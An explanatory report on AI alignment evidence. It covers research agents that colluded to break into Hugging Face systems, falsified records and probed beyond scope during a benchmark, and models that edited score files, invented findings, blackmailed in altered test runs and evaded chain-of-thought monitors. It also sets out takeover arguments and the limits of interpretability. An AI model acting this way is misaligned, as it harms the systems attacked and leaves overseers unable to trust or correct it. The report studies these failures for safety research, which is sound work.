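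These were exceptions, and many other agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of this. The agents aimed these efforts at the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

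Pachocki cites the incident as an example of the first training method's weakness. The agents respected the boundary against manipulating people, but they crossed others and violated the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as an attempt to raise their own scores. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. If so, behaviour that the company had deliberately encouraged became harmful in a new setting.

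### Whether the incident was an outlier

OpenAI, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. The figures partly support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the instructions and software its customers get could reduce their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

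But the same behaviour had appeared two months earlier, on much more routine work. On 8 May an agent in a training run couldn't open the linked documents it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into an internal system to reach the internet. Four days later another agent lacked a file of protein data and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Dead links and missing files are common in office work, so at least one part of the "rare" combination occurs often.

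OpenAI also found in its own review that training had rewarded such conduct. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website with a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and received a positive reward. In one of the runs that produced the research model, the rate of such out-of-bounds probing rose as training went on. As in the invented example above, the scorer missed the cheating and training strengthened it. CyberScoop reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

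The hundredfold reduction benefits customers, but it is weaker evidence about the models' values because some of it came from instructions to stay within bounds. A model that behaves much better when reminded has mostly shown that it follows reminders, whereas Pachocki's value alignment has to hold even when nobody has thought to give one. The reduction also doesn't help in training runs that lack those instructions, and the models picked up the habit during training.

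Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to investigate whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's explanation of where it came from is fairly credible, since it reflects badly on the company's training, but nobody else has checked it.

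The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company could therefore run into this behaviour without making its models any larger, and a rule that limited only the size of training runs would not cover such a case.

### Better and worse from one model to the next

Eleven days after OpenAI published its technical report, Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited advances from long-running work at the company. This is the strongest recent claim that alignment is improving along with capability, and Pachocki has access to the evidence and a record of being candid when it was unwelcome. But he gave no figures. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how often each model misbehaved on the same tasks, including tasks unlike any that OpenAI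 had used in training.

Another, more general reason to expect improvement is that a more capable model should understand better what people want, which would ease many early worries about machines taking instructions too literally. But many of the Hugging Face agents understood that the attack was out of scope and still took part, so greater capability may help a model understand the rules without making it more inclined to obey them.

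GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow in October, but OpenAI withheld it after internal tests. Mowshowitz quotes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

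The tests caught the problem and OpenAI gave up a flagship release because of it, which is how the system should work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. But if GPT-6 Astra really was better aligned than its predecessor, the improvement didn't carry over to the next version, less than a month later. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, which matters to anyone deciding whether to train a larger model. OpenAI said it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build future GPT-6 models from it. The extra training could correct the deception or teach the model to deceive in ways the tests don't catch.

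Pachocki himself warns that progress in alignment that generalises "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

### The argument that training produces the wrong goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares think that no amount of care with current methods will be enough. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes an argument that one can set out in five premises:

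1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not choose the drives that form inside them.
2. Many different sets of drives would produce the behaviour that training rewards, so the set that actually forms will almost certainly be one that nobody intended.
3. Once a system becomes much more capable, or meets situations very unlike its training, those drives will lead to behaviour far from what people want.
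4. A system far more capable than humanity could satisfy its drives better by taking control of resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.
5. The first failure of this kind would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

They illustrate the second and third premises with human evolution. Ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy and left more descendants. Those descendants inherited the taste for sweetness and later used modern chemistry to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Someone who had watched early humans eat fruit would have had trouble predicting this. The authors think a system's good behaviour in training is similarly weak evidence of what it would do with far greater powers.

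The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers them in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He takes seriously the idea that AIs will end up with many strange, inhuman drives, but he denies that catastrophe necessarily follows. He argues that a developer needs an AI that follows instructions and rejects catastrophic options in the situations it will actually face, not one whose values would be safe to pursue with unlimited power. People accept something similar in each other, since an accountant can have very peculiar private desires and still never embezzle.

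His reply makes the problem smaller but leaves a hard part. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says the most fundamental difficulty is "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject a real opportunity to seize power the first time it gets one, and developers can't give it one as a rehearsal. He proposes that developers first get a model to follow instructions in tests where failure does no harm. They would then make sure that it wasn't merely pretending, and study how well its behaviour carries over from harmless tests to dangerous situations. He shares the book's view that the first serious failure could be the last, but disagrees with it about whether people can learn enough beforehand from tests that are safe to fail. The Hugging Face agents fell short at the first of his steps, because they ignored their instructions in a test that OpenAI had believed was contained.

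Amodei had replied to a related argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, six months before the incident. In the version he discussed, a model trained on many kinds of task learns that gaining power helps with most of them, and so acquires a general tendency to seek it. He objected to treating this loose argument about incentives as proof, particularly because it relies on the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers had instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from pretraining, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. But Amodei accepted a weaker argument, that training is unpredictable and that some of the strange behaviours it produces could turn out to be persistent and destructive in a very capable model.

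Nobody in the dispute contests the first premise, which is close to Pachocki's own description of AI as grown more than designed. The incident supports the second premise, because the agents had picked up habits of probing and colluding that OpenAI did not want and had partly rewarded by accident. But these habits were less alien than the book would lead readers to expect. The desire for a good mark, helpfulness towards colleagues and reluctance to deceive a stranger are all familiar in humans, which fits Amodei's picture of characters inherited from human writing. However, the scruples in the agents' reasoning rarely changed what they did, so a humanlike character may offer less protection than he hoped.

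Some evidence also supports the third premise. OpenAI acknowledges that the message board took the agents outside the conditions in which it normally trains them, and their conduct got much worse there. The motive labels are also relevant to Amodei's dispute about power. Of the 100 agents examined, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, which they expected to be useful for many purposes. This is a small-scale case of what the power-seeking argument predicts, although the agents wanted these things to pass a test.

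The incident provides almost no evidence about the fourth premise. The agents reasoned in plain view about what they were doing, and the attack faded after many of them stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside their control had shut them down. Nobody can infer from this what a system more capable than every human expert would do. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the last two would still expect each more capable model to cause more damaging incidents, which would be a reason to slow down but not to stop permanently.

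Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, the fifth premise matters a great deal even to people who think the book overstates its case, because they are counting on later mistakes being small enough to learn from.

### Trusting a model too soon

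Good but imperfect alignment brings its own danger, because a model may behave well enough that people stop checking its work while its remaining failures are still frequent or serious enough to cause a disaster. No sensible company would let an obviously unreliable model guard a data centre or train its successor, whereas an almost perfectly reliable one might deserve the job.

If a model did something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000, most people who used it would never see this happen, but a company that ran a million tasks a day would have about ten serious failures daily. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble the work the model will really do.

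Even that calculation assumes that failures are independent, as they roughly are among human employees. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses and can prompt each other to misbehave. If 500 copies each misbehaved 1% of the time, independently, on average five would be misbehaving at once, and the chance of hundreds doing so together would be negligible. But in the Hugging Face attack, 533 agents were active on the message board during the main period, and more than 90% of them took part.

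If a model's trained values fail in a new situation, the failure matters more when the model has replaced existing safeguards than when it adds to them. A model that watches for intruders alongside human guards can fail without making security worse than before, as long as the guards stay alert. The risk grows when a company dismisses the guards, or when the work becomes too large for people to do.

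The investigators were in this position themselves, because the transcripts were so long, often many millions of tokens each, that they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them, but they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without it.

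## How much interpretability reveals about a model

A developer can record every number a model computes. No neuroscientist has comparable access to a brain. But the record of a long task contains billions of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability researchers have to work out what they mean.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped that developers would one day scan a finished model and have a high chance of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. They would then correct the model through training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI scans before and after treatment. He wanted to look inside the model because behaviour is a poor guide to deceit, and he wrote that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

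Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that a dependable scan of very advanced models would be possible within 5 to 10 years, which means by 2030 to 2035. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. At the end of 2026, researchers can detect some problems by examining a model's internals, but nobody has shown that they can reliably detect most.

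### Activations, features and circuits

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. At the first layer, the activations encode little more than the token itself. The middle layers add the results of their computations, and the activations at the last layer determine the model's prediction of the next token.

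Researchers found that some neurons in image models each responded to one recognisable thing. A neuron that responded to cars, for instance, took part of its input from neurons that responded to wheels. But most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. Researchers call this superposition. A feature is one such combination, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

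One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Anthropic used it to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its medium-sized models. One feature represented literal or figurative hedging or hesitating. But Amodei believed that even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of the total at most.

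Features that act on one another form a circuit. If someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

A feature can also be active without affecting the answer, so researchers test its effect by changing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A pattern for "spider" appears partway through processing, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

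### From a prompt to an explanation

The spider experiment used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later.

Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *h*′ those at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The Jacobian matrix ∂*h*′/∂*h* records how much each number in *h*′ would change if each number in *h* changed slightly. The researchers averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix *J* per layer. To read a new activation, they compute softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)), where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last activations into scores for each token, norm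 rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out the words that an activation generally disposes the model to produce, and filters out those that depend on one particular context.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", which the model can answer with 49 without writing out any steps. They used the lens to break its activations into named patterns and traced how strongly each pattern contributed to the next. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order. The pattern for 42 received input from the one for 21 and from another for "doubled", which suggests the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation.

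They tested this account by swapping patterns. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the model's answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, but replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which number it replaced, so the later steps were calculating with it.

The explanation is missing its beginning. Changing the patterns for 4 and 17 made almost no difference, and 21 appeared already worked out. Across the whole calculation, most of the influence on the answer flowed through activity that could not be identified using the lens.

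An experiment on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, independently supports the order of the steps. The researchers estimated the patterns differently, by averaging activations over many prompts. Altering the 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71, altering the 42 only at around layer 79, and altering the final result only in the last few layers. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found this particularly convincing, as he says in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited. His team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model weaker than Claude. Some of the results held up, but the arithmetic result did not. Nanda thinks his team may have made a mistake or the model may not be capable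 enough, so it remains unclear how far such explanations carry over from one model to another.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers know what intermediate steps to expect when a model does arithmetic, but not when it has a hidden aim, so they test their methods by training a hidden aim into a model. A team led by Marks trained a model to believe that the AI scorers used in training have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes or advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to pander to these biases and to conceal this. Other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it.

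Several teams succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools, but this does not show that they needed the tools. A reader replying to a later essay by Nanda pointed out that purely behavioural tricks, such as writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue, had also been powerful on this model. The reader suspected that such tricks would work less well on commercial models, because companies train those much harder to sound agreeable. If so, examining a commercial model's internals may reveal more than examining its outputs, even though the outputs were enough in the experiment.

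In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues re-examined the same model with the J-lens. They gave it ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe, and read the lens just as the model began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the top 25 words, even on unrelated prompts. In a comparison model without the planted objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. An older tool, the logit lens, showed neither word in the misaligned model.

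Nanda was very impressed, because the original search had taken many researchers a while. But Gurnee's team already knew the answer and was counting two words it had reason to expect. Most of the list was words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to notice the two that mattered. Nanda also warns that such narrow training tends to disturb a model's internals, for example by keeping representations of the planted subject active all the time. An aim that emerged by accident during long and varied training might leave a much fainter trace.

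A second experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. When the model began answering a request for an ordinary function to check credit card numbers, the lens ranked "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" highly, although nothing in the request invited deception. These words already ranked highly earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating in reinforcement learning. The lens may therefore detect familiarity with cheating as well as an intention to cheat.

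### Inspecting models before release

Anthropic's researchers have also applied the lens to transcripts from the company's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score. "Realistic" appeared in the lens's output as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In another test, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when it changed course.

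In these cases, anyone who read the transcript carefully could have found the misconduct. The lens added evidence about the kind of failure, which matters because a model that writes false figures out of confusion needs a different remedy from one that is trying to make them look plausible. But the words the lens shows need careful interpretation. In a third case, the model silently corrected a tool's wrong output, and "hiding" appeared before the output had come back. The researchers trace the word to the instructions, which had described the model's use of tools as private.

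Sometimes the lens supports a more innocent explanation for behavior that looks dishonest. An auditor let Claude Opus 4.5 search for anything it liked, and the model looked up interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these and reported progress that it had invented. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or falsehoods in material a model reads. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this on a first reading. It explains why the model said nothing about the search results, but it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

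An older blackmail scenario provides the best example of something ordinary tests missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut it down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, and the model never attempted blackmail. In 71% of the runs it remarked that the situation was a test. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

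The researchers then removed the patterns for these and similar words. Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). So its perfect record had depended partly on recognising the test. It still refused in the large majority of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

Nanda objects that removing the pattern for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and that what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects a real effect, because the original model didn't attempt blackmail even when it said nothing about a test. It said nothing about one in 29% of its runs, or about 52. At the altered model's rate, one would expect about four blackmail attempts in those runs, but there were none. The sample is small and comes from only six prompts, but it suggests that recognizing the test without saying so played a part.

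### What the methods leave out

The J-lens reads less than a tenth of a model's internal activity, according to Anthropic. When the researchers removed that part, Claude could still write fluently and pick facts out of a passage, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. The rest handles what the model does by routine. For example, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so something outside the changed patterns was guiding that writing.

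Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that if training reinforces a kind of misbehaviour often enough, it might become automatic, and the lens could then miss it. The out-of-bounds probing that OpenAI's training had rewarded could have become automatic too, though the lens experiments don't test whether it did.

The lens can also only name concepts that fit into a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. In one trial, an AI investigator used the lens to answer questions about six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as it did with a more resource-intensive method that describes activations in sentences. On a transcript in which the model had cheated to get a reward, the investigator scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the other method. These scores are uncertain because the researchers took the correct answers from that other method, which may be unreliable.

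In a March 2025 fireside chat, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda discussed recent findings that cast doubt on the practical usefulness of sparse autoencoders, and the field's waning enthusiasm for them. He has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he has become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that learns from the activations of labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, which direction separates them. Probing takes very little compute, but researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for, and a probe may find information that the model never uses.

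By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up on fully understanding models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he proposed judging methods by how well they perform on measurable safety-related tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, where adding or subtracting a direction in the activations had worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

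Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and a 2026 experiment shows both their value and how easily people can misread them. The passages that most strongly activated one feature were scientific prose, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing". The J-lens instead associated it with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28, which supports the second reading. Nanda now considers both tools useful but flawed. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique" is free of these faults.

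Interpretability methods are a long way from reliably detecting most problems in a model. The gap is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a commercial model has. Researchers can calculate what share of planted faults a method finds, but they can't do the same for faults that training produces by accident.

### What a clean inspection proves

Nanda once believed that looking at an AI's thoughts was a realistic way to make very powerful systems reliably safe, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He rejected this argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), published in May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks interpretability has flaws just as deep, including superposition and the errors built into its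 tools. He does not expect current research to provide high reliability for superintelligent systems by any method, where high reliability means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He leaves open what thousands of automated researchers might achieve.

He also points out that proving a negative is very hard. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have overlooked one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden aim, and that an inspection detects half of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models. It will flag 50 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones, and pass 50 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones. Being flagged therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 53%, while passing lowers it only to about 5.5%.

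If the inspection detected 95% of hidden aims, a clean result would be very useful, because it would lower the chance that the model has one to 0.6%. If it detected only 10%, the chance would still be 9.5%, and the inspection would be almost useless. An alarm can be weak evidence too. If the inspection detected half of hidden aims but wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models, an alarm would raise the chance to only about 16%. But researchers can follow up an alarm by altering the pattern and running the model again, whereas a clean result gives them nothing in particular to check.

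Finding no harmful aims in a model is evidence of safety only if the inspection would probably have found any that were there. To show that it would, developers could plant many kinds of aims in models, have auditors who haven't been told what was planted search for them, and publish how often the auditors succeed. The planted aims would have to resemble those that might arise by accident, which is hard to ensure because nobody knows what those look like.

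The inspectors would also have to examine the model in the right situations. After the coding model that had learned to cheat went through safety training, it behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as a programming agent. The J-lens showed words about deception on programming prompts and none on others. Anyone who had examined the model only in conversation would have found no sign of the problem in its behaviour or its internals.

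A clean result is also less informative if training has shaped what inspectors see. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to act in the task itself. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more prominent on the lens during ordinary work. The model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated bug. When the researchers removed the patterns for the new words, the score rose to 0.22, so in this case the words reflected something that guided the model's behaviour. But the experiment shows that a developer can change what appears on the lens without training directly on conduct. An inspector who finds "honest" there should run the removal test before being reassured.

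To get around the problem of proving a negative, one reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. A further reply was that an explanation can look complete while its details still contain unexplained behaviour.

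Developers answer that interpretability doesn't have to be complete to help. Amodei wrote that it is not "an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance lets people diagnose more problems. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't feel comfortable claiming that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring a model, and offer it as one tool among several. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of a model's written reasoning with monitors that directly access its internals. Nanda also sees value in using several methods, since one may catch what another misses. That benefit shrinks when the methods share a weakness. He notes that the J-lens and the more expensive sentence-writing method both rely on how a model represents its vocabulary, so their agreement corroborates the findings only somewhat.

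Critics doubt that interpretability should be one of the safety layers. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that people could probably achieve whatever they wanted from interpretability better without it, especially when countering deceptive models. The blackmail experiment is good evidence against part of this argument, because the model had a perfect record on ordinary tests and the researchers learned the reason from its internals. But another reader of Nanda's essay raised the harder problem that even if interpretability reveals that a model is scheming, the evidence may not convince anyone else and doesn't obviously help people use the model safely.

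A company deciding whether to train a larger model can't yet inspect it. Researchers have to compute the J-lens separately for each model, and they could use it on the new one only after training had begun. Goodfire will also look at OpenAI's models at that stage.

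## How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Researchers need special tools to read a model's activations, but a reasoning model writes out much of its thinking in ordinary language before it acts. A monitor, usually another AI, can read this chain of thought and flag signs of bad intent. Pachocki calls this monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment training has worked, but admits in the same essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

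### Why OpenAI leaves the reasoning ungraded

A teacher who marks only final answers gives students no reason to tidy their rough work. If the teacher starts deducting marks whenever the rough work mentions copying, students will soon stop mentioning it, whether or not they stop copying.

OpenAI's training rewards the outcome of a model's reasoning and tries never to grade the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide its aims there. The final answer is less revealing, because training rewards answers for looking helpful and harmless. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that ungraded reasoning may contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

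OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and that stopping rivals from copying the model was secondary. Users who can read the reasoning may complain about ugly passages, and a company would then be tempted to train the model not to produce them.

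Early results were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

Google has some evidence that when training grades a model's reasoning, the model becomes less likely to mention its cheating there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run unconnected with any released model. During the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer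 couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This is one small experiment, but it supports OpenAI's rule.

### What a model has to write down

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, networks in which information moves from the first layer to the last and never back. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read it in again. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem that needs 400 steps in sequence then takes at least four passes, and the model has to write something down after each of the first three. It could do a 90-step problem without writing down any steps, as Claude did with the sum in the J-lens experiment.

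In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that models need to think out loud to complete some hard tasks. If the worst harms require long planning, as a model's escape from its developer's servers probably would, the planning should leave a written trace. The design doesn't guarantee that people could understand the trace, but models learn to write from human text and mostly keep using words as people do. Korbak and colleagues attribute this partly to luck. Models also tend to write down reasoning they could have done silently. That habit helps a monitor, but it is less dependable than the need to think out loud because training could weaken it.

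A model can also have bad tendencies that need no written reasoning. Pachocki accepts that leaving the reasoning ungraded will not reveal them. He claims only that it lets OpenAI monitor the extra capability that comes from reasoning. Whether that is enough depends on what the model controls. Stealing a company's data takes planning, but a model that already runs a power station might need only one bad command. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety by itself, because the harmful part of the reasoning can take place in the activations.

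Someone also has to read the reasoning in time to act on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about the attack for days. Marcus (2026) writes in *Red Alert* that OpenAI admitted better monitoring might have prevented the incident. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

### The warning of 2025

The paper by Korbak and colleagues appeared in July 2025 with 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Pachocki, Legg, Nanda, Shah and Dragan all signed it, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. They called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity", and listed ways in which developers could lose it:

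- much more reinforcement learning might let the reasoning drift away from readable English;
- developers might grade the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter;
- grading the answers might change the reasoning indirectly, since the same network writes both;
- new designs might let models do long reasoning without words.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure monitorability, which is how reliably an observer can detect a model's mistakes or bad conduct from its reasoning and actions. It also recommends that they publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. But according to the paper, a small loss of monitorability might be reasonable if grading the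 reasoning made a model much better aligned.

Fourteen months later, Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument over GPT-6 Astra had co-written this warning.

### Measuring monitorability

A monitor that flags everything catches every bad act, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless one. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. The team published most of its test data in April 2026, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can run many of the same tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less demanding method, in which another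 language model rates how readable the reasoning is and how much of the necessary working it contains.

These measures describe how a model reasons now. Researchers also test controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as an instruction to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model would struggle to reason differently even if it had cause to.

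OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reported low scores for models' ability to control their written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models scored below 10%, and reinforcement learning reduced the score more than tenfold. One model wrote a forbidden word, noted the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

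Six months later, the reassurance had largely gone. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives OpenAI's figures for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures are comparable with one another but not directly with scores for other lengths, because models have less control over longer chains.

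OpenAI also reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors. It stressed that the findings of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also said it had seen no evidence that Astra could conceal the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent-looking text.

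That defence covers only some of the results. The full safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also records a decline in OpenAI's standard tests, where nobody had asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra covertly holding back its abilities in an evaluation. However, monitors that see only a model's actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessor. Korbak, who was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, said then that monitors that see both actions and reasoning still worked reliably.

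### What is causing the decline

Pachocki gives three reasons. First, models now talk to people and other AIs while they reason, and developers have to supervise much of this communication. A message to another agent mid-task is both part of the model's reasoning and conduct that a scorer should check, so it is hard to grade the conduct without also grading the reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write out no reasoning.

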